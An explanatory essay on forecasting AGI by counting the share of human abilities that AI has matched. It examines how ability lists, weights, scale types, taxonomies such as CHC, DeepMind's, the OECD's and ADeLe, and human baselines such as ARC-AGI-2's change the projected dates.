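# Measuring AI progress by the share of human abilities that machines have matched

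## What the measure is and what a forecast needs from it

The share measure is the fraction of a list of human abilities that artificial intelligence (AI) performs at least as well as a chosen group of humans. Forecasters mainly use it to predict when AI will reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches humans across the whole range of mental abilities. A forecaster lists human abilities, calculates the share that AI has already matched, repeats the calculation some years later, and extends the trend to 100%. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) proposes one version, the AGI Score, which gives ten domains of ability equal weight and treats a score of 100% as AGI. Nils Nilsson's employment test applies a similar count to paid jobs.

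To write the measure as a formula, number the abilities on the list from 1 to n. Ability i has a weight wᵢ, which fixes how much it counts, and a mark mᵢ, which is 1 if AI has matched humans at it and 0 if not. The share is the sum of weights times marks, divided by the sum of the weights:

Share = (w₁m₁ + w₂m₂ + … + wₙmₙ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ)

With equal weights, the share is the number of matched abilities divided by n. Each ability counts as either matched or unmatched. An ability at which machines reach nine tenths of the human level adds nothing, and one at which they far exceed that level adds no more than one at which they barely match it. The share can therefore stay the same through years of real improvement.

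Suppose the measure covers ten equally weighted abilities, and AI had matched four of them in 2023 and six in 2026. The share rose by 20 percentage points in three years. At that pace, the remaining 40 points would take six more years, so the forecast would be general AI in 2032.

That date depends on five assumptions: the list is complete, the weights are fair, the rule for "matched" is clear enough that two people applying it would get the same count, growth is linear, and a score of 100% is meaningful. The table changes the list, the weights and the rule one at a time, keeping the rest of the toy case fixed.

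| Change to the toy case | Share in 2023 | Share in 2026 | Straight line reaches 100% in |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4/10 | 6/10 | 2032 |
| The list lacked two abilities that no machine has | 4/12 | 6/12 | 2035 |
| The four unmatched abilities deserve double weight | 4/14 | 6/14 | 2038 |
| A stricter rule strikes out one of the matches of 2026 | 4/10 | 5/10 | 2041 |

Each of these changes is modest, but they can move the date by up to nine years. Two counts also can't test whether progress follows a straight line, because many different curves pass through 40% and 60%. Reaching 100% means only that machines have matched every item on the list, whatever the items are. A machine could reach 100% on a list of ten board games, and nobody would call it general AI.

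### From abilities to test scores

An ability is a capacity that shows in many different tasks, such as reasoning or remembering. A task is one piece of work with a result that somebody can judge. Testers never observe an ability directly. They infer it from the results of tasks, and the inference can be wrong. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a proposal from Google DeepMind, calls for several tasks in different formats for each ability, because quirks in how a task is built can raise or lower the scores of people and machines alike. The proposal also calls for keeping the test items private, since a system that saw the answers in training may be recalling them.

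Most of the available evidence comes from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test items with a scoring rule. *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, calls the typical benchmark a "grab-bag of tasks" and uses FrontierMath, a set of 300 hard mathematics problems, as an example. A model that solves half of them is probably better at mathematics than one that solves a third, but this does not mean that machines are halfway to automating mathematics. An increase of 20 percentage points means 60 more problems solved, which could reflect a broad gain in skill or a single trick that works on 60 similar problems. The score is the same in both cases, so distinguishing them requires examining the problems themselves.

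To turn a benchmark score into a mark of 1 or 0, the forecaster compares it with a human baseline, which is the performance of humans on the same test. The choice of humans can change the mark. Burnell and colleagues propose a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, working under the same conditions as the machine. In *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026) criticize many published comparisons for using whoever was easy to recruit, such as graduate students or crowd workers. They report that on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, experts in the relevant field average about 70% and leading models score 85–88%. The mark is therefore 1 if the baseline is the average expert. It would presumably have become 1 much earlier if the baseline were ordinary adults,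 and it might still be 0 if the baseline were the single best expert.

Benchmarks also saturate, meaning that scores get so close to the maximum that the test no longer distinguishes between systems. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026) counts a benchmark as saturated when the scores of the top five models are statistically indistinguishable and close to the maximum. If the scores are indistinguishable but well below the maximum, it calls the benchmark stagnated, and the benchmark may still test abilities that machines lack. A harder benchmark usually replaces a saturated one. The old human baseline is then of little use, as Romero and colleagues point out, so somebody has to recruit and test people again.

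AI systems tend to have a "jagged" profile, meaning that they are far above human level in some abilities and far below it in others. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) cites a 2023 field experiment with management consultants, in which AI improved the work on some realistic tasks and worsened it on others that looked much the same. A single percentage doesn't show which abilities a system has matched, or how far above or below human level it is in each. For example, two systems can each match six of ten abilities and have only two of the six in common.

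### What kind of number the share is

Extending a trend requires arithmetic, and which arithmetic makes sense depends on the scale. In *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*, Stevens (1946) sorted scales by the operations that make sense on them. An ordinal scale gives only the order. For example, the Mohs scale ranks minerals from 1 to 10 by hardness, but the step from 3 to 4 need not equal the step from 8 to 9. On an interval scale, such as degrees Celsius, every unit is the same size. A ratio scale also has a true zero, so "twice as much" makes sense.

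Temperature shows the difference between the last two types. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science* explains that an object at 60 °C is not twice as hot as one at 30 °C, because the zero of the Celsius scale is arbitrary. The Kelvin scale starts at absolute zero, and on it the two objects are at about 333 and 303 kelvins, so the first is about a tenth hotter. Temperature differences don't depend on where the zero is, so a rise from 20 to 30 °C is half as large as a rise from 100 to 120 °C in any of the usual units.

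Perrier (2025), in *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence*, applies these types of scale to AI. A model's leaderboard rank is ordinal, while its training time is on a ratio scale. Perrier adds that a single linear scale of capability might not exist, since one system can beat another at some tasks and lose to it at others. This is the jagged profile described earlier.

The share is a count, so its ratios are meaningful: six abilities are one and a half times as many as four. The problem comes when someone reads the count as an amount of capability. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis*, a 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives the example of a mathematics test on which one person scores 6 out of 10 and another scores 4. It is absurd, the post argues, to conclude that the first person is 50% better at mathematics. The scores give a fair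 guess at who is better, but not at how much better.

Stevens's test is that a scale is not even an interval scale if it serves its purpose just as well with all its values squared. Suppose we use the share only to rank years by how capable AI was. Squaring the toy values of 40% and 60% gives 16% and 36%. The order is unchanged and 100% is still 100%, but a straight line through the squared values reaches 100% in the second half of 2035 instead of 2032. The data therefore support the 2032 date over the later one only if they favour the plain values over the squared ones.

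A forecaster can avoid this problem by forecasting only the number of matched abilities and claiming nothing about amounts of capability. Saying that "the number of matched abilities has grown by two every three years" doesn't require an interval scale of capability. But the forecast still requires that the count grow regularly and that a full count mean general AI is here.

### Karnofsky's missing axis

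In a 2021 blog post, *Are we "trending toward" transformative AI?*, Holden Karnofsky asked whether anything about AI capability grows that regularly. He was concerned with AI that can automate essentially all the human activities that speed up science and technology, but his argument also applies to AI that matches every mental ability.

Karnofsky considers extending a long-running trend one of the better ways to make a forecast, and gives world population as an example. Forecasters can predict when it will reach 10 billion by extending the existing curve, because statisticians can estimate the population directly and everybody agrees that it is growing. Elections are harder to forecast but still tractable, because they have a fixed date and hundreds of polls whose past accuracy forecasters can check. In his view, transformative AI has no comparable measure of "transformativeness" that goes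 up every year.

The obvious thing to measure is how capable AI systems are, but Karnofsky writes that this would work only if progress were "polite", and he sees no reason to count on that. In one polite sequence, AI would pass a fourth-grade science exam, then a fifth-grade one, and go on through a PhD and a published paper to work worthy of a Nobel Prize, at an even pace over decades. In another, it would learn to do the jobs of truck drivers and assembly-line workers first, then teachers and IT support, then doctors and lawyers, and finally scientists. But machines played superhuman chess in 1997, well before they could reliably tell pictures of cats from pictures of dogs, which was the subject of a public contest in 2013.

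He suggests two other orders in which AI might gain abilities. It might match the hardest things insects can do, then mice, then monkeys, then humans, in which case it might not match a fourth-grader until the end. Or it might do anything a person can do in one second, then in ten seconds, and so on. Even an observer of a child's development would find it hard to extrapolate without having seen a child grow up, because nothing about an eight-year-old shows that she is a third of the way to founding a company.

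Karnofsky's last piece of evidence is anecdotal and concerns disagreement among specialists. He reports seeing one AI researcher call a result huge while another called it minor, and he concludes from his own experience that experts would fiercely dispute any definition of the vertical axis. Surveys do not obviously resolve the disagreement. In the 2017 survey he thought best, researchers gave a median date of about 2061 when asked when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, but about 2138 when asked when all occupations would be automated.

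The chess example, in which a machine masters chess before cats and dogs, is only a small problem for the share measure, because a count doesn't depend on order. The other two progressions are much worse for it. If AI climbs from insect to human, the count of matched human abilities stays near zero for decades and then rises almost all at once. If AI moves from tasks that take seconds to tasks that take hours, every ability on the list improves together, and whether each one counts as matched depends on how long a task the rule for "matched" requires. *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem* does allow for a favourable case. If someone can split a critical capability into enough fairly independent parts, and is willing to bet that the parts will arrive at more or less random times, the number already matched gives some idea of how close the whole is. Independence is a strong condition, since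 a single advance in training can lead AI to match several abilities at once.

Karnofsky's solution was to track quantities that underlie capability instead of capability itself. He compared this to heating a pan of water. Someone watching only for bubbles would see no trend as the water warmed from 70° to 150° Fahrenheit, but a thermometer would show it getting closer to boiling at 212°. He made the same point with the first weeks of COVID-19, when hospitals were quiet but the case count, still small, was growing exponentially. For AI, he had in mind quantities such as the size and cost of models, and he relied on Ajeya Cotra's Bio Anchors report, which followed this method.

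A forecast based on the boiling-water analogy needs a quantity that rises steadily and a known value at which the change comes. We know water's boiling point from experience, but general AI has not yet arrived, so a forecaster has to estimate the AI equivalent of 212° by argument. Such estimates can be far off, as the Bio Anchors report shows. Astral Codex Ten's retrospective, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, credits the report with foreseeing the present boom and getting right most of the assumptions that its contemporaries attacked. But the reviewer no longer finds its headline forecast, centred on the 2050s, plausible, and puts the current range of opinion at the late 2020s to the 2040s.

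Karnofsky wrote before most of the current attempts to supply the axis. Epoch AI, a research institute, now publishes the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which gives each model a single score based on the method of *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025). The evaluation group METR measures time horizons, the length of task that a system can complete. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) rates how demanding each test item is. Romero and colleagues want to tie such ratings to the world's population, so that each step up a scale divides the number of people who would succeed by the same factor. *Artificiality's First Exam* (2026) goes further and proposes a ratio scale, and it checks whether measurements made with different reference models are proportional, as temperatures in kelvins and degrees Rankine are.

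Measures have now been proposed for the vertical axis, but they do not agree. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis* compares the ECI with time horizons. Over the same years, one chart is close to a straight line and the other curves upward, and the post argues that neither is an interval scale of capability. In March 2026, Burnell and colleagues still saw "no clear framework" for measuring progress towards AGI.

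## Dividing human abilities into a list that can be counted

Calculating the share of human abilities that machines have matched requires a total number of abilities. Human abilities do not come in units, so the total depends on how people divide them. If someone splits "memory" into five abilities, the list gets longer and the share can change even though no AI system has changed.

In the earlier toy example, AI had matched four of ten equally weighted abilities in 2023 and six in 2026. Suppose memory is one of the ten, and a second forecaster replaces it with five entries: memory for facts, stories, faces, routes and promises. For simplicity, assume AI matches all five at the same time.

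| How the list treats memory | Share in 2023 | Share in 2026 | Straight line reaches 100% in |
|---|---|---|---|
| One entry | 4/10 | 6/10 | 2032 |
| Five entries, which AI had matched by 2023 | 8/14 | 10/14 | 2032 |
| Five entries, which AI matched between 2023 and 2026 | 4/14 | 10/14 | 2028 |
| Five entries, which AI has yet to match | 4/14 | 6/14 | 2038 |

If AI had matched four of the ten abilities on a list by 2023 and six by 2026, it would match the rest by 2032 at the same rate. Splitting memory into five entries can change that date, depending on when AI matched memory. If it did so by 2023, the split raises the 2026 share from 60% to 71%, but the date stays the same because four entries remain and AI still gains two every three years. If AI matched memory between 2023 and 2026, the split moves the projected date of general AI four years earlier, to 2028. If AI had not matched memory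 by 2026, the date moves six years later, to 2038.

Giving each of the five parts of memory a fifth of the weight restores the original figures, but this assumes that memory as a whole counts as much as reasoning or vision. Anyone who draws up a list therefore needs a rule for deciding where one ability ends and the next begins.

### CHC theory and the ten domains of the AGI Score

Psychologists have a statistical rule for people. When many people take many different tests, their scores are correlated: those who do well on one vocabulary test tend to do well on another and, less strongly, on arithmetic. In 1904 Charles Spearman attributed these correlations to a single general factor, which he called g. Factor analysis extends his idea to several factors. It treats a person's score on test j as a weighted sum of a few unobserved factors, plus a remainder peculiar to that test:

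Scoreⱼ = λⱼ₁F₁ + λⱼ₂F₂ + … + remainderⱼ

The weights λ are the test's loadings, which measure how strongly it depends on each factor. If there is only one factor and the scores are standardized, the correlation between two tests equals the product of their loadings, so tests with loadings of 0.8 and 0.7 should correlate at 0.56. When the vocabulary tests correlate with each other more than g can explain, the analyst adds a verbal factor, and does the same for other clusters of tests.

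Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory synthesizes about a century of such analyses. It has three levels, with g at the top, broad abilities such as visual processing in the middle, and many narrow abilities, such as induction or spatial scanning, at the bottom. Hendrycks and colleagues chose it because they consider it the best-validated model of human cognition and almost all the major intelligence tests that psychologists give one person at a time now follow its design. They also cite critics of the theory, including Gary Canivez and Eric Youngstrom.

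Three of the ten domains concern memory: working memory, the storage of long-term memories, and their retrieval. Two cover sight and hearing, under the names visual processing and auditory processing. The other five are speed, mathematics, general knowledge, on-the-spot reasoning, and reading and writing. Each domain divides into narrower abilities with sample tasks. For theory of mind, which is part of reasoning, a can of Pringles contains mouldy crisps, a shopper called Mary carries it to the cashier, and the system must say whether she is likely to know about the mould. For visual reasoning, it must pick out the flat shape that does not fold into a cube. For long-term memory storage, the tester asks about the plot of a film from the previous weekend. The tasks are illustrations rather than a fixed exam, so graders can use the best tests available at the time, and two graders can give different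 scores.

The list deliberately leaves out physical skills such as movement and touch, because it is meant to measure the mind and not the quality of its sensors and limbs. The speed domain does include how fast a system can move a mouse pointer, which blurs the boundary a little. Social ability has no domain of its own and is divided among theory of mind, the recognition of facial expressions and common sense. The sample items are specific to English, and Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that they are not culturally neutral.

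CHC theory does not require ten abilities or specify which ten to use. Hernández-Orallo's *Identifying artificial intelligence capabilities* sets out a version in which long-term storage and retrieval form one ability, while processing speed and reaction speed are two. Hendrycks and colleagues split long-term memory and merge the two kinds of speed. Newer versions of CHC theory also separate learning from retrieval, so the split is defensible, but it affects the score. GPT-5 gets 0 out of 10 for storage and 4 out of 10 for retrieval. Averaging these into one domain and weighting the resulting nine domains equally would raise its AGI Score from 57% to 61%.

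Other researchers have divided the same theory differently. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) keeps only five domains, one of which combines verbal knowledge, auditory processing, and reading and writing. *Benchmark Profiling* (2025) also has ten abilities, but defines them to show which mix of skills a benchmark rewards. It notes that CHC abilities are correlated and not mutually exclusive, and it considers mild overlap desirable. Overlap is harmless when the aim is to diagnose a benchmark, but in a count of abilities, whatever two entries share is counted twice.

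### Lists that experts drew up

Burnell and colleagues at Google DeepMind rely on laboratory experiments, brain imaging, studies of patients and computer models of cognition. This evidence can distinguish abilities that correlations between test scores might not. For example, they cite research showing that the ability to learn a skill by practice can be separate from the ability to learn facts.

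Their taxonomy has eight basic faculties:

- perception, which covers sight, hearing and the direct reading of text
- generation, which covers speech, text, movement and the control of a computer
- attention
- learning
- memory
- reasoning
- metacognition, the ability to monitor and control one's own thinking
- executive functions, such as planning and the inhibition of impulses

Two of the ten faculties, problem solving and social cognition, are composites that draw on several of the basic ones. Including them is useful for diagnosis, since a system might reason and remember well but fail to combine the two. In a count, however, they can penalize the same weakness twice, because a system that reasons badly will probably also solve problems badly and so lose two entries out of ten.

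Burnell and colleagues leave speed off their list of faculties because it depends partly on hardware and network connections, but they want testers to record it in every test. They do not list creativity separately because it is hard to isolate, and they mention touch, smell and the sense of temperature but do not develop them in detail. They do not claim that theirs is the only correct way to divide the mind. The taxonomy describes what a system can accomplish, regardless of how it works, and they expect AI to develop abilities that it does not cover. Some systems already perceive with lidar, which measures distances with laser light.

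Each system is meant to get a profile showing what percentage of a human sample it outperforms on each faculty. The three profiles in the paper are hypothetical. Burnell and colleagues judged existing benchmarks insufficient for producing real profiles and found large gaps in metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition. They said they were working with academics to build the missing tests.

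The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, had experts write scales for nine areas of ability, called the AI Capability Indicators. They cover language; vision; creativity; problem solving; social interaction; the manipulation of objects; robotic intelligence; metacognition and critical thinking; and memory, knowledge and learning. The work took five years. According to the OECD, 32 experts wrote the chapters of the technical report and another 25 reviewed them. Each scale has five levels, meant to lead up to full human equivalence. An abbreviated version of the language scale follows.

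| Level | What a system can do | Typical task |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Matches keywords in text in one language, without reasoning or knowledge of the world | Keyword search |
| 2 | Produces grammatical language in the best-resourced languages, with basic problem solving | Analysing sentence structure |
| 3 | Reliably gets the meaning right, with some logic and social reasoning, in a variety of languages | Grading essays |
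| 4 | Interprets context, draws on web-scale knowledge, and handles speech and text in many languages, including rare ones | Dialogue |
| 5 | Captures style, tone and humour, thinks critically with up-to-date knowledge, and learns any language from little data | Describing what happens in a video |

The OECD put the most advanced language models at about level 3. It placed GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, at level 2 for social interaction, where level 4 includes attracting a waiter's attention. These ratings date from 2025, and newer systems have since overtaken the ones rated.

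The indicators give bodily skills more room than the other lists do, with separate entries for manipulation and robotics. They also describe levels in words, which are easier to picture than a percentage. A reader can imagine a machine that grades essays but has trouble holding a conversation. But each level combines several things. The language scale covers six dimensions, from the number of languages to the capacity to learn. In problem solving, language models could take in problems stated in everyday language, which is level 3, but the kinds of problems they could handle reliably were closer to level 1. The top level also often exceeds human ability. Nobody can learn any language on the fly from a small sample, or has the "unlimited" social memory described in level 5 of social interaction. A forecaster who counted an ability as matched only at level 5 would often be requiring machines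 to do more than an ordinary person can.

The number of indicators varies even within this project. The *OECD AI Capability Indicators Technical Report* (Bortolaso, 2025) lists ten, the tenth being consciousness, while the main report lists nine. A measure of occupations' exposure to AI that the OECD published in 2026 also uses nine.

### Rating the questions

*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, by Lexin Zhou and colleagues, describes ADeLe ("annotated demand levels"), a method that starts from test questions and rates how much each one demands on 18 dimensions. Ratings run from 0 for no demand to 5 or above. Eleven dimensions are cognitive, such as verbal comprehension, logical reasoning, and knowing what one does not know. Five are fields of knowledge. The last two are atypicality, or how unlikely the question is to have appeared on the internet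 or in textbooks, and volume, which reflects how long a competent person would need for the task.

The last two dimensions measure other sources of difficulty so that they aren't mistaken for lack of ability. If an exam gives a point only for ten correct additions in a row, a student is more likely to miss the point than if one addition were enough, but the arithmetic is no harder. The longer task gets a higher rating for volume and the same rating for quantitative reasoning. A nineteenth score measures how hard the answer is to guess, and is 75% for a question with four options.

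The developers wrote a rubric for each dimension, with three sample questions for each level, and had GPT-4o apply the rubrics to 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks. To check GPT-4o's ratings, five people rated a sample of the questions and then agreed on a consensus. GPT-4o's ratings had a rank correlation of 0.75 to 0.94 with that consensus, depending on the dimension.

A model's ability on a dimension is the level at which it succeeds half the time on questions where no other demand is higher. To find it, the developers fit a logistic curve:

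Probability of success = 1 / (1 + e^(k(d − a)))

Here d is the demand level of a question, a is the model's ability and k sets the steepness of the curve. When d equals a, the exponent is zero and the probability is one half. On knowledge of natural sciences, Llama-3.1-405B had an ability of 4.3 and got 62% of the relevant questions right. If someone padded the test with copies of the hardest questions, that percentage would fall below 40%, but the ability would still be 4.3 because the success rate at each level would not change. The ability also does not depend on which other models took the test.

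The ratings can also be used to predict whether a model will answer a question correctly. If a model has abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2 on four dimensions, and a question demands 0, 4, 1 and 0, the model will probably fail because its second ability is too low. For each of 15 language models, the developers trained a simple statistical predictor on the demand ratings and compared it with predictors that used the text of the questions. On questions similar to the training ones, the ratings-based predictor was about as good as the others at telling successes from failures, and its probabilities were more accurate. On new tasks and new benchmarks, it was substantially better.

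This is a real advantage over a list based on expert judgment alone, because the division of abilities could have failed to predict new results and did not. But it does not show that 18 is the right number. Some dimensions overlap considerably. Two of the correlations between them exceed 0.8, and both involve abstraction. The developers treat two dimensions as separate if somebody can write a question that is high on one and low on the other. Hernández-Orallo, also one of ADeLe's developers, uses a similar rule for an earlier list of 14 abilities, separating two abilities if a system could conceivably master one and fail at the other. If such a rule is taken literally, abilities could be divided endlessly. For example, a system could conceivably add but not subtract, and it is easy to write questions that need only one of the two. Hernández-Orallo acknowledges a tension between keeping abilities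 distinct and keeping their number manageable, so the length of the list is partly a matter of convenience.

ADeLe's first version covers only text, and few of its questions require a high level of spatial reasoning or understanding of other minds. It also doesn't include human ability levels, so it can't be used to calculate the share of abilities that machines have matched until someone places people on the same scales, as Romero and colleagues set out to do.

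The four lists divide the same mind in very different ways:

| List | Entries | Memory | Knowledge | Social ability | Speed | Bodily skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hendrycks and colleagues | 10 | 3 entries | 1 entry | Spread over other entries | 1 entry | None |
| Burnell and colleagues | 10 | 1 entry | Part of memory | 1 entry | None | Part of generation |
| OECD | 9 | 1 entry, shared with knowledge and learning | Same entry as memory | 1 entry | None | 2 entries |
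| ADeLe | 18 | None | 5 entries | 1 entry | None | None |

A system might have encyclopaedic knowledge but forget every conversation as soon as it ends. ADeLe can credit it with five of 18 entries for its knowledge and has no entry for the forgetting. On the list by Hendrycks and colleagues, the system earns at most one of ten entries for knowledge and fails another because it lacks long-term storage. The difference comes entirely from how the lists divide abilities. A forecaster can at least calculate the share on two or three lists and see how far apart the forecast dates are.

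### Whether machine abilities divide where human ones do

Factor analysis identifies abilities from differences between people, so it does not detect an ability that everyone has. For example, legs don't explain why some sprinters are faster than others, because all sprinters have them, but a machine without legs or wheels could not race at all. In the same way, a list of the factors behind human test scores may omit abilities that all human test takers share. The list can also divide abilities in ways that are wrong for machines. Hernández-Orallo points out that two quite different capacities may appear as one ability because they happen to be correlated in humans, while two similar ones may appear separate because they depend on different genes or parts of the brain.

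Researchers can check this by running factor analysis on AI models instead of people. The results so far look little like CHC theory. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) reviews two early attempts. In 2023, Ryan Burnell (later the first author of the DeepMind taxonomy) and colleagues analysed 29 language models and found three factors: comprehension, language modelling and reasoning. The statistical fit was below the usual standard in social science, which the researchers attributed to the small sample. David Ilić and Gilles Gignac then found a general factor that accounted for 65.6% of the variance, and a second that mixed reading and writing with specialist knowledge.

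Two studies found even less structure. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) analysed 156 models on ten benchmarks and found that a single factor explained 75% of the variance. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) used principal component analysis, a related method, on five benchmarks of knowledge, mathematics, programming and science. One component explained 90% of the variance, though the study included only 19 models.

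Language models differ enormously in size and training, and bigger, newer models tend to be better at everything, so finding one large factor in their scores is not enough to conclude that machines have one ability where humans have ten. In the 2023 study, the comprehension factor correlated at 0.70 with the logarithm of model size. If psychologists tested children aged 4 to 16 without recording their ages, they would also find one large factor, because the older children would read, count and draw better. The choice of tests matters too, and *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* takes its own result partly as a sign that many popular benchmarks measure the same thing.

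The method also misses abilities that don't vary among machines, just as it does with people. GPT-4 and GPT-5 both scored zero on long-term memory storage. If every model lacks an ability, the models don't differ on it and the method finds no factor for it, however much its absence matters in practice. The single factor is therefore compatible with the jagged profile, because models can improve together on everything that benchmarks test and remain at zero on an ability that benchmarks don't test.

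*The Catastrophic Paradox of Human Cognitive Frameworks in Large Language Model Evaluation* (2025) goes much further and rejects CHC tests for language models. It attributes any general factor in these models to correlations in the training data, the models' architecture, their sensitivity to prompts and the way they break up text, and concludes that the factor has nothing in common with human g. That may be right, but the supporting "theorem" lists these four influences without deriving the conclusion from them. The preprint also puts the chance that eight models all got perfect scores on a 50-item test by guessing at about 10⁻¹²⁰. This shows that the models weren't guessing, but it is weak evidence that the test measured nothing, because a test that was too easy for them would give the same result.

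Defenders of a human list have a good reply to most of these objections. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that humans are the only existing example of general intelligence. If general AI means AI that matches humans, then the list should contain what humans can do, however the machine's own abilities are organised. I find no answer to this in the factor studies. But the reply justifies only the choice of abilities, and the share measure also needs a reason to count each of the ten as a tenth of the way to general AI.

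### Human tests for machines that use tools

Most of these lists borrow tests, or ideas for tests, from human psychology. Davis, in *Using human skills taxonomies and tests as measures of artificial intelligence*, objects that such tests are designed for humans. A person who passes a science exam almost certainly has common sense, so the exam doesn't check for it. An AI system might answer an exam question about the particles in melting iron but be unable to say whether a watermelon can be folded.

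Davis draws four consequences. Questions that are easy for people can be hard for machines, and vice versa, so a test's calibrated difficulty no longer applies to machines. Changes in wording that people would hardly notice can turn a right answer into a wrong one. Tests seldom reward admitting ignorance, although a machine's failure to do so can be serious. A test of ordinary length may miss rare but grotesque errors that could later cause a disaster.

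Davis wrote when GPT-3 was a leading language model, and today's best systems would presumably handle many of his examples. But his argument does not depend on those examples, and the newer lists reflect much of it. Hendrycks and colleagues include common sense and the avoidance of made-up facts, and recommend rewording questions to catch systems that have memorized the answers. Burnell and colleagues want tasks that are easy for people and hard for machines, and they count metacognition as a faculty. Grotesque errors are harder to account for, because a list of abilities records what a system can do, and an error that occurs once in 100,000 attempts barely affects that.

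Hernández-Orallo also points out that when people say "AI" can do A and B, they have often meant that one system does A and another does B, whereas a single person does both. General-purpose models have made this less common, but a forecaster still has to decide whether six matched abilities means six in one system or six across all systems. Davis notes that matching six abilities across all systems does not guarantee that any one system has all six.

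Tools also change which abilities are worth listing. Hernández-Orallo cites evidence that people remember fewer facts now that they can look them up, and argues that tests should allow such tools, as many mathematics exams allow calculators. If the tester allows a search engine, a question about a historical date measures the ability to search. Burnell and colleagues acknowledge this problem but still prefer to test the whole system with its built-in tools, and to give the human sample the same tools. Hendrycks and colleagues, by contrast, call web search and very long inputs "capability contortions", which let a system compensate for poor recall and a missing long-term memory and make it look more general than it is.

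Both positions are reasonable, but the same system can score differently under each. A chatbot that looks up everything it can't recall may match people on memory for facts under the first rule and fail under the second. The first rule also makes the list unstable over time. As new tools spread, some human abilities become less important and others more important, so a count from 2026 and one from 2036 might not cover the same abilities.

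Before any of these lists appeared, *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence* (Adams, Arel and colleagues, 2012) raised a more basic doubt. It considered it "practically impossible" to develop a comprehensive and fine-grained measurement system for AGI, because human general intelligence is so varied. Two people at the same overall level can have very different strengths, and one person can be far better in one domain than in another. The paper encouraged precise measures of particular capabilities, but for AGI as a whole it fell back on Nilsson's goal of a system that can learn to do any of thousands of human jobs. It also proposed seven test scenarios as milestones, drawing on theories of how children develop.

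Nobody has quite proved Adams and colleagues wrong since they published their set of competency areas in 2012. The lists of Hendrycks and colleagues and of Burnell and colleagues are broad, but neither comes with a complete set of tests. ADeLe is fine-grained but covers only text. Its cognitive dimensions derive from Hernández-Orallo's 14 abilities, which were based partly on the 2012 competency areas.

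## Deciding when an ability has been matched

To assign an ability a 1 or 0 in the share formula, a forecaster has to choose which people the machine must match, how high it must rank among them, what tools it may use, and at what point in its improvement, which can take decades, the 0 becomes a 1.

### Which humans

Hendrycks and colleagues use as their standard the range of skills that one well-educated adult often has. They explicitly rule out a "superhuman aggregate" of everything that educated people collectively know. Burnell and colleagues propose a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, because real-world situations call for knowledge and abilities that people usually develop fully only in adulthood and through schooling. Romero and colleagues use the world population, including babies and people with age-related cognitive decline, and warn that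 AI may meet this "human level" more easily than one based on educated, healthy people. They use the population only to fix the units of a scale on which researchers can then place any group, so a forecaster who needs a single threshold still has to pick one group.

Even a single set of human results can give very different standards. ARC-AGI-2 is a set of visual puzzles that Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2025), in *ARC-AGI-2*, tried out on 407 people. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids in which an unstated rule turns one grid into the other, and the solver has to apply the rule to a new grid. The participants worked in 90-minute sessions and received $115–150 for attending, plus $5 for each puzzle solved. ARC Prize (2025), the foundation behind the benchmark, gave the average test taker's score as 60%, but also reported a score of 100% for a "human panel" because at least two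 people had solved every puzzle. Other ways of counting give further figures:

| Human score | What it counts |
|---|---|
| 60% | The average test taker, as reported at launch |
| 62% | Successful attempts on all the test grids people tried, including many that did not make it into the benchmark |
| 66% | Successful attempts after the developers had selected the puzzles |
| 75% | The same selection, with the results grouped by puzzle |
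| 100% | Puzzles that at least two people solved |

A machine that scored 80% would be well above the average test taker and well below the panel. The panel's 100% is guaranteed by how the puzzles were selected and is not any person's score. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) reports that about nine or ten people tried each candidate puzzle and that the developers discarded those that fewer than two people solved. This rule is slightly lenient, because a puzzle with several test grids qualified if two people each solved at least one of them.

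A group can reach a high score on this rule even if its members are mediocre. Suppose ten people each have a 30% chance of solving any given puzzle, independently of one another. The chance that at least two of them solve it is

1 − 0.7¹⁰ − 10 × 0.3 × 0.7⁹ ≈ 0.85

The panel scores 85% when each member scores 30%, and 99.8% when each member scores 60%. Real puzzles vary in difficulty, so the actual figures would differ, but the gap between a person and a panel isn't specific to ARC-AGI-2. On *ARCANA* (2026), a test of analogical reasoning, people averaged about 69%, while 96% of the tasks were solved by at least two people. Only one of the six people who tried a task based on Kepler's second law solved it, and that person happened to know the law.

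Some developers set an even higher standard. *TasteVal* (2026), which tests the ability to design and interpret AI experiments, has at least two experts attempt each task and uses the best attempt as its baseline. Recruiting more experts could raise that baseline but not lower it, even if none of them were more skilled than the first two. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* lowered the baseline for that benchmark, the successor to ARC-AGI-2, from the second-best player on each level to the median player.

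The average is the natural standard for the share measure if general AI means a machine as able as a typical person, and the panel is the natural standard if it means a machine that can do anything some people can do. Using the average for some abilities and the panel for others is harder to defend, because some abilities would then count as matched years before others only because their tests used a lower standard.

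### The quality of human baselines

Many benchmarks have no human baseline. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of benchmark papers, found that 146 compared models with people and 305 did not. In *Position* (2025), Wei, Paskov and colleagues argue that baselines need to be more rigorous and transparent before comparisons between humans and AI can mean much. In a workshop version, *Model Evaluations Need Rigorous and Transparent Human Baselines*, they reviewed 113 human baselines, found shortcomings in the methods, and turned their framework into a checklist.

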